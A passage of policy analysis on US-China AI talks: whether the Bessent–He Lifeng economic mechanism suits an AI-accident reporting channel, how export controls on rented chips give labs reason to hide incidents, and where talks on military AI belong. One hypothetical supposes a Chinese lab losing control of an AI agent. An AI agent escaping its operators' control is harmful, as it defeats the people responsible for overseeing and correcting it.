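Bessent's other duties cause a more serious problem. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule on foreign data centres, although the Commerce Department issued it. The official who asks China to report its AI accidents therefore leads a department that helps to decide which chips Chinese companies may rent. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of an agent on a cluster of smuggled Nvidia chips in Malaysia,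 an honest report would help the Treasury to find smuggled chips, so both the laboratory and Beijing would have good reason to keep quiet.

There is also a good case for keeping the AI talks within the economic mechanism. He Lifeng is a vice-premier and Bessent is the lead American official on relations with China, so each can get answers from other ministries that the diplomats in Geneva could not. The separate Geneva dialogue met once, while the economic mechanism has met at least eight times and gives both governments something they would not want to lose. Beijing's choice of which talks to suspend in 2022 and 2024 suggests that this shared interest protects talks better than formal independence does.

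The new chip rule did not disrupt the Shenzhen summit, but both leaders wanted a friendly meeting that week. The talks have not yet been tested at a time when either leader wanted a dispute.

The trade mechanism was probably the best place to start the dialogue, because its members could get it approved, but it is a poor place to run the incident channel. Bessent and He could keep political charge of the dialogue and give the channel to technical offices that do not enforce export controls, with instructions to keep it open when other meetings stop. Beijing could still close the channel in a crisis over Taiwan, as it halted the talks on accidents at sea. But it would then lose warnings about threats to its own hospitals, a greater loss than a cancelled meeting on climate change.

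Talks on military AI need yet another set of people, because neither a Treasury secretary nor He can tell the Pentagon which operations are "major". The two militaries' working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and officers discussed safety at sea and in the air in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) does not mention AI in its account of these meetings. In September the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, and that would be a natural place to write down what Trump and Xi are supposed to have agreed.
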